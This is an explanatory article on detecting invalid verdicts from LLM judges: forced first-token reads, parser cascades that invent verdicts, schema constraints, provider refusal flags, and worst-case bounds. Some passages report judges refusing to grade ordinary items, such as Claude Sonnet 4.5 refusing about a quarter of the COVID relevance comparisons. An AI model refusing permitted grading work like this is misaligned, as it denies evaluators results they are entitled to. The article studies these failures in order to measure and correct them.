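# Detecting when an LLM judge is not actually judging

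## How a judge produces a verdict, and when there is none

Developers of language models often use one model, the judge, to grade the output of others. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge reads an answer and returns a score or a preference. Developers use these verdicts as benchmark results and, increasingly, as rewards for training new models. The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

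A figure like that counts every recorded verdict as the judge's assessment of the answers, but sometimes the judge refuses, runs out of tokens, or answers some other question in the prompt, and the software stores a number anyway. Such a record is an invalid judgment. Finding one requires knowing what happens between the question and the stored number.

### The prompt

Suppose two chat models have answered an MT-Bench question about business etiquette in Japan. A script pastes the question and both answers into a template, together with a rubric (what to value in an answer) and an instruction about the format of the reply. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the judge model P receives the material x combined with the context C, mostly the template, and generates the evaluation E.

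Zheng and colleagues described three ways to ask an LLM judge for a verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge names the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, from 1 to 10 in their prompt. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution for the judge to compare against. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 20 models on one question takes 190 pairings. Single-answer grading avoids this, but its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. Reference-guided grading requires obtaining a solution first, but it can help a great deal. On ten mathematics questions, each run in both answer orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference.

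For the etiquette question, the default pairwise prompt asks the judge to explain its comparison briefly and then finish with A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, so that software can find the verdict.

### Two ways to read a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out in detail, turns these scores into probabilities:

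p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of p, called the log-probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −2.3 means a probability of about 10%.

In the generated readout, the judge writes its reply token by token until it stops or reaches a length limit. A parser, typically a few text-matching rules, then searches the reply for the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) accepted only explicit decisions such as "the answer is X", because a judge names both responses repeatedly while it reasons.

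A first-token readout gets a verdict without generating a reply. The pipeline runs the model once over the prompt and looks up the probabilities of the allowed verdicts at the position where the reply would begin. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) rates news summaries this way, reading the logits of the digits 1 to 5. The pipeline then divides each digit's probability by the total for all five (renormalising), and many pipelines take the probability-weighted mean of the digits as the score. If 3, 4 and 5 have renormalised probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the summary scores 4.2. This method takes little compute, has no sampling noise and can never produce a parsing error. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark, computes its headline win rate from the log-probabilities of a single token.

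Renormalising also discards how much probability the model gave the five digits in total. They sum to one after the division whether they held nearly all of the model's probability or a trillionth of it, so the pipeline returns a score even when the model was about to write something else. Villuri and colleagues call this a forced read. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already warned that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where the model is likely to refuse.

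Some pipelines combine the two readouts. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI preferences, the labelling model first wrote out its reasoning. The pipeline then appended that text to a second prompt and read the log-probabilities of "1" and "2". *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that once a judge has reasoned in prose, the verdict token copies a decision already reached in that prose. A probability close to 1 at that point is therefore poor evidence that the choice was easy.

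### Constrained decoding

Pipelines that generate text can also use constrained decoding to rule out parsing errors. Before each token, it checks which tokens the required format permits and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. After the softmax, the forbidden tokens have zero probability and, as *XGrammar* (2024) explains, the probabilities of the permitted ones keep the same ratios to one another.

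Suppose a judge model would begin its reply with "I" with probability 0.90, leading to the reply "I can't compare these", with A at 0.06 and B at 0.02. If the format allows only A or B as the first token, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The log will contain a well-formed verdict, probably for A, and no sign of the refusal.

The position of the verdict in the output format matters. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses a schema that puts an explanation field before the verdict field, so the judge still reasons first and the constraint only ensures that a complete verdict follows. This removed the parse failures of a judge that had been running on a very small reasoning budget. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking tokens ensures neither that the output finishes nor that its content is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that a rigid schema can leave a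 small model too little room to work through a problem, so it gives a wrong answer in a valid format.

### From recorded score to reward

The verdict a pipeline stores can differ from what the judge wrote. To counter the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed, so a stored tie may appear in neither reply. If a reply contains no verdict, the pipeline has to retry, drop the item or record a fallback value in place of a score. Dropped items are easy to miss. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes how the developers of a small Portuguese model discovered that their judge had refused to score two of the six safety prompts in their benchmark, whatever the candidate had answered. The category average was therefore based on only four prompts, which the original report did not show.

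How much an invalid judgment matters depends on how its score is used. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) therefore argues that validity is a property of the judge together with the rule that uses its score. One bad record among hundreds changes a benchmark average little, but training applies each record to a particular response.

A judge's scores can enter training through preference pairs. For the Japanese model family described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled several responses to each prompt and had a judge, gpt-oss-120b, score them. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" example and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one for DPO, a training method that makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. This filter removes close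 calls, but it doesn't check whether a low score came from a failed reading, and a response with such a score could easily become the rejected example.

The other route uses the score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the standard setup that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge answers True or False to each criterion of a rubric, and the response earns the criterion's weight for True and zero otherwise. Read literally, that rule gives the response zero whether the judge answers False or refuses to answer. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) has the judge award points per criterion, adds them up and clips the parsed reward to the range from 0 to 1. Its judge grades every sampled response at every training step, which produces so many replies that nobody reads them.

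Many of these systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model being trained writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the judge or reward model scores each, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every response i:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

The reward r(i) matters only relative to the others in its group. Four responses with scores 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely. Scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 yield the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this bias toward groups with little variation. It also notes a later variant that drops the division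 but gives less weight to hard questions that only a few responses got right. With or without the division, all responses in a group share one mean, so a single invalid score changes the advantage of every other response.

### Five kinds of outcome

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, classifies every call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. This section adds two more outcomes, a reply that avoids a decision without refusing and a verdict that parses correctly but does not depend on the answer being judged. The examples assume a prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 10.

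| Outcome | What came back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid verdict | An allowed score that results from assessing the answer | A comment on two factual errors, then 4 |
| Malformed output | A completed reply that the parser cannot map to an allowed score | "Score: high", "7–8", or 11 |
| Refusal | The judge, or its provider's filter, declines to grade | An empty reply with the stop reason "refusal" |
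| Hedge | Discussion without a commitment, or a retreat to a tie or middle score | "Both readings are defensible", or a 5 given to avoid choosing |
| Content-independent verdict | An allowed score that would have been the same whatever the answer contained | An 8 for an empty answer |

The malformed examples come from the error analysis in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which also lists replies that hit the length limit before reaching a score. These should be counted separately if possible, since the judge had not finished. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) raised the limit for one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, because its long reasoning could use up the allowance, and the pipeline would have logged a parser failure. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that some judges also return JSON, a structured text format, that is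 empty but syntactically correct, so a check for broken syntax does not catch it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat refusals and malformed output differently when they measure consistency. They count malformed output as disagreement, because the judge did complete a response. They exclude refusals, because no judgment took place and because counting refusal as another label would make a judge that refused everything look perfectly consistent.

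Refusals and malformed output usually leave a trace that software can count, such as a stop reason or an unparsed string. A score of 5 given to avoid choosing leaves no such trace, and neither does a verdict that doesn't depend on the content being judged. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge built on Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty answers, each time in the correct format.

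### Invalid, wrong and biased

A judgment can be mistaken without being invalid. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a word problem about a bookshop purchase whose total is $280, with two candidate answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 listed the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and declared that answer right, although it reached $280 when asked the question without the candidate answers. Its verdict is still a valid judgment because it read the answers and worked out the sum, even though it made an error in the addition.

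GPT-4's verdicts on the etiquette question are an example of bias. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 found it more detailed than the answer from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. When the order was reversed, it found Vicuna's more detailed. Both explanations discuss what the answers contain, so the judge probably assessed two similar texts and was swayed by their order. However, bias and invalidity look the same on a single item, because a judge that always picks the first answer without assessing its content would make the same choices.

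*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an invalid judgment. A prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model Qwen3-4B how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The model put nearly all its probability on "A", the answer to the quoted question, but the scoring code looked only at the five numbers and still returned a forecast. The same thing could happen to a judge. Of the 131 grader configurations in the evaluation toolkit OpenCompass, Guo and colleagues counted 27 that quote a lettered question and take the judge's first A or B as the grade. If B stands for "incorrect" and the answer to the quoted question is also B, a judge that starts by answering the question will be recorded as failing the response, even though it hasn't graded it.

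Many invalid verdicts can be found without any labels, whereas finding a wrong verdict requires knowing the right one. Agreement with human raters is a poor test of whether a verdict is valid, since an invalid verdict will sometimes match the human label by luck.

### The judge is a configuration

So far "the judge" has mostly meant a model, but Usami and colleagues define it as the combination of a checkpoint (the exact trained weights), chat template (the markup that separates system, user and model turns), rubric, decoder, parser and serving backend. By this definition, changing any one component creates a new judge. There is evidence that nearly every component matters.

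The wording of the prompt is the best-documented influence on a verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two templates with the same meaning changed which response won the majority of repeated trials in 5 of 20 cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate on a classification benchmark. Moving from the basic prompt to the longest one cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, and designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. High accuracy on clear cases is evidently a poor guide to how a judge will treat ambiguous ones.

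Decoding settings limit how much a judge can write. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) lists these settings for each of its judges. One can write up to 8 tokens, another up to 512, and a third stops at the first line break. A judge limited to 8 tokens has no room for an explanation before the verdict, and a polite opening phrase could use up all 8.

A readout that works for one checkpoint can fail for another whose tokenizer splits text into tokens differently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) considered reading scores from 0 to 100 off the first token of a Qwen2.5-72B judge's output. A test before the main run showed that this model writes numbers one digit at a time. A coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8, and the study's quality threshold would have rejected every response without raising an error. The study switched to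 constrained decoding.

A judge's consistency can also depend on how the model is accessed. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent identical items to Claude Haiku 4.5 through the provider's direct interface and through an agent harness, software that wraps the model for multi-step work and chooses its own decoding settings. On summary coherence, the judge's agreement with itself on repeated identical prompts fell from 0.998 through the direct interface to 0.684 through the harness. A provider can also change a model's weights without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore store the model string that the provider reports with every call. This makes announced changes visible, but detecting an unannounced one would require running the checks again.

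## Replies that break the required format

A judge can read both answers and reach a decision, but the pipeline records no verdict if the parser does not accept the reply's format. Parsers also sometimes extract a verdict from a reply that contains none. Both errors arise in the code that turns text into a label, and both are easy to find if the pipeline keeps the raw replies.

### How replies go wrong

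Many prompts ask for the verdict at the end, so a reply that hits the token limit is cut off before giving one. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the parser failed on about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and on almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5. The limit was 4,096 tokens, while a typical explanation on this prompt takes a few hundred. The paper attributes the overlong replies to a generation bug in which a model at temperature zero can fall into repeating the same text until it is cut off. The pilot also limited Gemini's reasoning budget to 128 tokens, the lowest the model accepts, and the paper predicts that a normal budget would remove the problem. The 24% rate is therefore a poor guide to Gemini's behaviour under normal settings. Most items kept at least nine of their ten repeated verdicts, so the failures must have been concentrated in the rest.

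A very low token limit can cut off a judge's reply before it reaches a verdict. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of whether a student's solution is correct, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. Three of the models always reason before they answer and would have used up all 10 tokens on reasoning, so Laddha and colleagues ran them only at the higher limit.

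Other replies contain a clear verdict but in the wrong format. Chat models often put data inside Markdown code fences, which are lines of three backticks that mark text as code. A JSON parser that reads the whole reply fails at the first backtick. Usami and colleagues ran a local copy of Devstral Small 2 on 612 comparisons and told it to return only one JSON object with the single key "winner". All 612 calls finished, but 211 replies (34.5%) came in code fences and so didn't follow the required format.

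In a related study of code grading, Usami and colleagues also rejected replies with additional or repeated keys. When a key is repeated, common JSON libraries silently keep only the last value, so a reply that names A and then B as the winner would count as a vote for B. Smaller formatting errors have the same effect as a code fence. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces inside keys and verdicts.

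Sometimes a reply has valid syntax but uses a label the prompt didn't offer. Biskupski and Kleber asked judges whether two statements were "similar" or "not_similar", and GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral NeMo 12B sometimes answered "somewhat_similar". That counts as malformed output, although it probably reflects a real assessment that neither label fit.

A judge can also name several options without choosing one. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and safety. Two of its three prompts show the required line as "Relevance: A/B/Tie". A judge fails to choose if it copies this line unchanged or narrows it only to "B/Tie".

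A judge may solve the user's problem instead of grading the answers, as Qwen3-4B did in Guo and colleagues' forecasting test. The parser can then read part of the solution as a verdict, even when the question is not multiple-choice. For example, if the question is how many moons Mars has and the judge writes "Mars has 2 moons", a parser that takes the last whole number from 1 to 5 records a score of 2.

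### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict parser throws away real decisions over trivial faults. A lenient one recovers them but may also produce decisions that the judge never made. Laddha and colleagues use a lenient design, a cascade of six rules that the parser tries in order until one matches:

1. "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" inside a LaTeX box, the format that the longer prompt requests
2. either word in Markdown bold
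3. a labelled verdict, such as "verdict: ..." or "the answer is ..."
4. a reply, first line or first word that is, or starts with, one of the two words
5. a sentence pattern such as "therefore, ..." or "the solution is ..."
6. the last occurrence of either word anywhere in the text

If a rule matches more than once, the parser uses the last match, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its intended verdict. If no rule matches, the parser returns "Undefined", which counts against the judge's accuracy.

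At 8,192 tokens, the first rule handles most replies. At 10 tokens, rules 4 to 6 do most of the work, so the loosest rules apply where the judge has the least room to state a decision. The sixth can turn almost any remark into a verdict. These invented replies show what the published rules would record:

| Reply | Decision expressed | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "To determine if the student's answer is correct," (cut off by the limit) | None yet | Correct |
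| "I can't tell whether this is correct." | None | Correct |
| "My options are CORRECT and INCORRECT." | None | Incorrect |
| "I found nothing incorrect." | Approval | Incorrect |

A judge's replies can be easy to parse even when most of its verdicts are wrong. With 10 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in the study, produced a parseable verdict 94.0% of the time, but only 43.2% of its verdicts were right. The two student models had solved about 73% of the problems on average, so a judge that always wrote "correct" would have scored far better. This doesn't prove that the model was not judging, but logging which parser rule matched each reply would show how many of these verdicts came from stray words.

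As a last resort, Laddha and colleagues' parser for scores from 1 to 5 similarly takes the last standalone whole number in that range. It would turn "The summary leaves out 3 of the main events" into a score of 3.

Mikhailov and colleagues instead use a parser that accepts prefixes ("Response A"), translated labels and resolved option lists ("A/B/Tie: B"). It rejects missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions, unfilled templates and anything longer than 10,000 characters, and it never infers a verdict from free text. This seems the better policy for a judge whose scores will feed into anything else, because a count will reveal missing verdicts but not invented ones.

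Biskupski and Kleber loosened their parser during the study because they did not want to drop Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading model, over minor formatting errors. Accepting a reply with a missing bracket is harmless in itself, because the decision is still clear. However, a change made in response to one model's mistakes helps that model most. A fair comparison would apply the looser parser to every reply, including those from models that had already failed the format test.

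### When "INCORRECT" counts as "CORRECT"

The sixth rule in Laddha and colleagues' cascade ignores "correct" when the letters "in" come directly before it. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, describe what happened when their parser lacked such a safeguard.

One study measured how often small models abandon correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. Simple text matching can't grade these conversations, since "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but retracts it. The study therefore used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge to label each response CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. But the parser first checked whether the judge's reply contained the string "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it read INCORRECT labels as CORRECT.

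The first graded run of Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 190 correct verdicts, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear, along with a perfect score for the model's initial answers. Aamir and Adil knew that both results were impossible. They had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters does not get every question right on TriviaQA, the benchmark they used. In a later screening of 300 questions, the model got 46.6% right. They changed the parser to match whole words and to test for INCORRECT first.

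With the faulty parser, the study's main measurement, the flip rate, could only have been zero. A model "flips" when it gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, so a flip is counted only if the second answer gets an INCORRECT verdict. With the corrected parser, the full study measured a flip rate of 41.8% for this model.

Before trusting any label, Aamir and Adil recommend checking a judge's results for zero counts of outcomes that certainly occur and for accuracies that are implausible for the size of the model. This check needs no labelled data and takes a minute, but it works best on gross errors. A parser that misread one INCORRECT in ten would have left a believable distribution. Running a few handwritten replies with known verdicts through the parser before the study begins catches some of the errors this check misses. In this case, a single test reply containing INCORRECT would have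 exposed the bug.

The repair was quick because Aamir and Adil had separated generation from grading. The transcripts took hours to produce, but regrading them took about 1,000 judge calls per model and a few minutes. A pipeline that also stores the judge's raw replies only has to rerun the parser.

### Format compliance and valid verdicts

"Percentage of well-formed replies" can mean two different things, and Mikhailov and colleagues report both. Strict format compliance is the share of replies that follow the requested layout exactly. The valid-verdict rate is the share of expected verdicts that the parser recovers, whatever the layout. These are some of their results for prompts that ask for one criterion at a time without reasons, averaged over the seven languages:

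| Judge | Strict format compliance | Valid-verdict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 94.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.1% | 69.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B broke the required format equally often, but the parser recovered nearly all of Claude's verdicts and lost almost a fifth of Llama's. Measuring strict compliance alone would have made the two models look equally reliable. The strict compliance rate is still useful to anyone who plans to use a simple parser, since it estimates how many replies that parser would reject.

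Both rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In English, the valid-verdict rate of Qwen2.5-7B was 99.4% with one wording and 31.3% and 20.6% with the two others. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 43.3% with the first wording and 85.3% and 100% with the others. The first wording was thus the best for the smaller model and the worst for the larger one, which leaves little hope of finding a prompt that is safe for every judge. Language matters too. Judges failed to give a valid verdict on 23% to 26% of Yoruba items whatever the wording, and a pooled average would hide this problem.

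Format failures can be mistaken for poor judgment. Mikhailov and colleagues count an invalid verdict as an error in their main quality measure, macro-F1, which gives A, B and Tie equal weight. When Phi-4-mini's valid-verdict rate in English fell from 99.0% to 52.3% between two prompt wordings, its macro-F1 fell from 38.4 to 17.5. They chose their prompts by a vote based only on parseable verdicts, and for English this selected the wording that made almost half of Phi-4-mini's verdicts invalid.

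Replies that break the required format also distort comparisons between experimental conditions. When judges rated all five criteria in one reply, asking for reasons raised average macro-F1 by 1.4 points. But the average gain was zero among the seven judges with at least 90% valid verdicts in every condition.

The broadest comparison of formats comes from Biskupski and Kleber, who tested 37 models. Most date from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, so the failure rates say little about current models. The comparison between formats is more likely to hold up. They requested four formats:

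- an explanation followed by the verdict at the very end
- a verdict in double square brackets anywhere in the reply
- a JSON object, with other text allowed around it
- a JSON object and nothing else

Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably followed the format that puts the verdict in brackets and the one that allows text around a JSON object. Only a few consistently returned pure JSON, and results were mixed when the verdict had to come at the end. The two reliable formats are the ones that let the parser ignore everything around the verdict.

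Each model graded only 15 items per format, all free of sensitive content. That is enough to rule out a very unreliable judge but too few to confirm that a judge is reliable, because one that formats all 15 replies correctly could still have a true failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. On the full datasets, most of the 12 finalists formatted about 99% of their replies correctly, but harder material revealed more failures. When a long prompt with worked examples was used with a dataset of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), models of up to 32 billion parameters formatted only 74% to 85% of their replies correctly. Some of the format errors on the full datasets were refusals.

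### When to stop a run

Some studies set a limit on invalid output before they start. Usami and colleagues put a judge on hold and publish no reliability results for it if more than 1% of its replies are invalid. *Pinned and Still Unstable* checks the error rate after every repeat of its benchmark and aborts if the rate is above 1%, or above 0.5% after the first repeat.

Under this rule, Usami and colleagues withheld the Devstral results. In an earlier study they had excluded gpt-oss-20b, which gave invalid replies in 33 of 612 cases (5.4%), even though under their neutral prompt it chose the answer labeled as preferred in the benchmark 98.0% of the time.

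Dropping the replies that break the format and analysing the rest can skew the sample. A third of Devstral's comparisons were between two identical answers, and the rest were between a better and a worse one. With the neutral prompt, Devstral put 22 of the 102 replies about identical answers in code fences, but 166 of the 204 replies about different answers. Dropping the fenced replies would leave 118, of which 80 concern identical answers, so the share of comparisons between identical answers would rise from a third to about two thirds.

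A second prompt told the judge to declare a tie unless one answer was materially better. It led to 23 fenced replies out of 306, compared with 188 for the neutral prompt. Identical answers and this prompt both favour ties, so perhaps Devstral used fences mainly when it named a winner. If so, dropping fenced replies would also inflate the share of ties. Readers can't test this explanation because the public records do not include the text of the replies.

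Usami and colleagues left code fences in place, even though a fence does not make a verdict harder to read, because they had fixed the required output format in advance and were testing whether the judge met it. That is a sound reason for an audit. A developer who just needs a working judge can add fence removal to the parser, document it and reprocess every reply. The 1% limit is a convention rather than a derived value. It allows six bad replies in 612, few enough for someone to read them all.

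### Requiring a schema

Constrained decoding, described above, prevents most of these problems. After its pilot, *Pinned and Still Unstable* enforced its explanation-then-verdict schema on every judge, using the provider's interface for Gemini and a forced tool call for Claude. Gemini's parse failures almost disappeared, and in the main experiment at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid on every benchmark. The study recommends schema-enforced verdicts as standard practice.

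It is less clear why enforcing a schema worked so well. A schema does not stop a model from repeating itself inside the explanation field until it reaches the token limit, and such a reply would still fail to parse. The study concludes that the constraint probably also steered the model away from the repetition. Enforcement is not always necessary. In a later experiment by Usami and colleagues, a local version of Qwen3.5-35B returned valid JSON in all 2,910 calls without a schema and without any need to remove code fences.

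A schema guarantees that a verdict is in the required format, but not that the judge assessed the answers. A judge that would have written "somewhat_similar" has to pick one of the two permitted labels, and the record no longer shows that neither fitted. Some judges give valid but meaningless verdicts even without a schema. The Llama-3.1-8B judge that named a winner between two empty answers also named one in all 40 comparisons where both answers contained only whitespace. All of those replies were already in the required format, so a schema would not have changed them.

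Enforcing a schema also removes parse failures as a warning sign. *Pinned and Still Unstable* discovered the runaway generation because a quarter of the replies failed to parse. With a schema from the start, the failure rate would have been close to zero and nobody would have had a reason to look. It is therefore worth running a few hundred items without the schema first and reading every reply that fails. Once the schema is enforced, the pipeline should still store the full reply and the reason generation stopped.

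## Refusals, hedges and ties

The stop reason is often the only sign that a judge refused. A hosted model's API returns it alongside the text of the reply, so a script that reads only the text will miss it.

### How a refusal reaches the pipeline

Some refusals come from the provider, whose safety system halts the call and returns a flag, usually with no text. The flag is the stop reason "refusal" in Anthropic's interface, the finish reason "content_filter" in OpenAI-compatible interfaces, and SAFETY or RECITATION in Google's. None of these looks like a technical fault. As *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* points out, Anthropic documents a refusal as a normal response with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so code that retries only on errors won't retry it.

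Bellibatlu and colleagues keep all known refusal flags in one list, ignore capitalisation when matching them, and store the original string with every record. A script that checked for only one vendor's flag would report a refusal rate of zero for every other vendor.

Other refusals are ordinary text, such as "I'm not able to compare these responses", and the stop reason shows a completed reply. Bellibatlu and colleagues count these as malformed output because their refusal category covers only what the provider flags, so their refusal rates are minimums.

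Searching for typical phrases finds some written refusals and misses others. Manacá's developers used a simple rule of this kind to check whether their model had refused 218 harmful prompts. The rule flagged 212 replies as refusals. The developers read the other six and found four more refusals, in wording that the rule did not cover.

### A false format-failure rate

One of the four tasks in Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark gives the judge a query about COVID-19 and two passages, and asks which passage is more relevant. There are 250 items. Each appears in both passage orders and under two equivalent wordings, which makes 1,000 calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced these outcomes:

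| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of attempted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 | 58.3% | 77.6% |
| Refusal | 249 | 24.9% | – |
| Malformed output | 168 | 16.8% | 22.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other 22 judges refused none. Three models from one vendor had very different refusal rates, so a developer can't infer a judge's rate from its vendor or the topic.

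Sonnet broke the format in 168 of the 751 calls that the provider did not halt, or 22.4%. The provider halted another 249 calls before Sonnet gave any judgment, so these refusals are not evidence about its ability to follow a format. A pipeline with a single counter for missing verdicts would add them to the 168 malformed replies and report that Sonnet broke the format 41.7% of the time.

Empty replies and malformed replies need different repairs. Someone who believed the 41.7% figure might rewrite the format instruction or loosen the parser, but neither change would recover a verdict from an empty reply. The remaining 22.4% is still a serious format problem. It depends on the prompt, with a malformed rate of 32.7% in one arm of the experiment and 12.2% in the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that two of their five templates for this task do not tell the judge to answer with only the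 letter.

### Which verdicts go missing

The simplest way to handle refusals is to drop them and average the rest. That would be harmless if refusals struck items at random, but judges refuse some topics far more than others. If m is the share of items refused, dropping them shifts the average score by

observed mean − true mean = m × (mean of answered items − mean of refused items)

Suppose a model's answers deserve an 8 on ordinary questions and a 4 on dangerous ones, which make up a quarter of the total. If the judge refuses to score the answers to the dangerous questions, the report will show an average of 8 instead of the correct 7. Adding more questions of the same kinds would not reduce the error.

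The wording of the prompt can also change whether a judge answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues define the refusal discordance rate as the share of pairs in which the judge refuses exactly one of two equivalent wordings, and the consistent refusal rate as the share in which it refuses both. Their counts for Sonnet give both rates. Sonnet refused 249 of 1,000 calls, which form 500 pairs, and 130 of those pairs contain at least one refusal. So 119 pairs must contain two refusals and 11 must contain one, which gives a consistent refusal rate of 23.8% and a discordance rate of 2.2%. Sonnet's refusals evidently depended far more on the item than on the wording.

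Even a low discordance rate matters in a study of wording. In those 11 pairs, the new wording changed whether the judge made a judgment at all, which is a bigger effect than changing the verdict. Dropping them removes some of the strongest evidence that wording has an effect.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between judges. Haiku judged every item but Sonnet refused some, so a difference between their results could come from the items. To check this, Bellibatlu and colleagues recomputed their results on the 187 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings. The estimates of sensitivity to wording changed by at most 0.008, so the difference in items does not explain the difference between the judges. The check cannot show how Sonnet would have judged the other 63 items, because it excludes them.

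### Worst-case bounds

A bound can show how much the missing verdicts might matter without any assumption about why they are missing. Suppose a judge's verdicts agree on A of N pairs and refusals make U pairs unknown. If v of the unknown pairs would have agreed, the true agreement rate is (A + v)/N. Since v must lie between 0 and U,

A/N ≤ true agreement rate ≤ (A + U)/N

The lower bound counts every unknown pair as a disagreement and the upper bound counts every one as an agreement, so the interval is U/N wide.

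For Sonnet on the relevance task, Bellibatlu and colleagues report an interval from 0.486 to 0.746, with 130 unknown pairs. The interval is 0.26 wide, so N is 130/0.26 = 500, which matches 250 items in two orders. A is then 0.486 × 500 = 243, and (243 + 130)/500 gives the reported upper bound of 0.746.

Agreement on 243 of the 370 known pairs would be 65.7%, but the paper's main results give 58.4% for this judge and task, which corresponds to 216 pairs. The two calculations probably treat some malformed replies differently. Using 216 would move the interval to between 0.432 and 0.692 without changing its width, which depends only on the number of unknown pairs.

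An interval of 26 percentage points is too wide to distinguish a fairly consistent judge from a poor one. Bellibatlu and colleagues still prefer it to a single figure that relies on an assumption nobody can check. The direct way to narrow the interval is to get verdicts on some of the refused items, from people or from a judge that does not refuse them.

### Two prompts that no model was scored on

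The same method works for average scores if each missing score can take any value on the scale. In the Manacá benchmark, the judge scored only four of the six safety prompts, and the two missing scores are enough to make the average uninformative.

On those four prompts, the final Manacá model averaged 9.00, and Tucano2-qwen, a rival Portuguese model built on Qwen3, averaged 9.75. Since each of the two missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, Manacá's average over all six prompts could be anywhere from (36 + 2)/6 = 6.33 to (36 + 20)/6 = 9.33. For Tucano2-qwen, the range is 6.83 to 9.83. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the two models cannot be ranked from these scores. In the larger test with 218 harmful prompts, Manacá refused 97.2% and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the larger test measured how often a model refused, while the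 judge scored the quality of its replies. But a reader who saw only the judge's averages would have picked Tucano2-qwen as the safer model.

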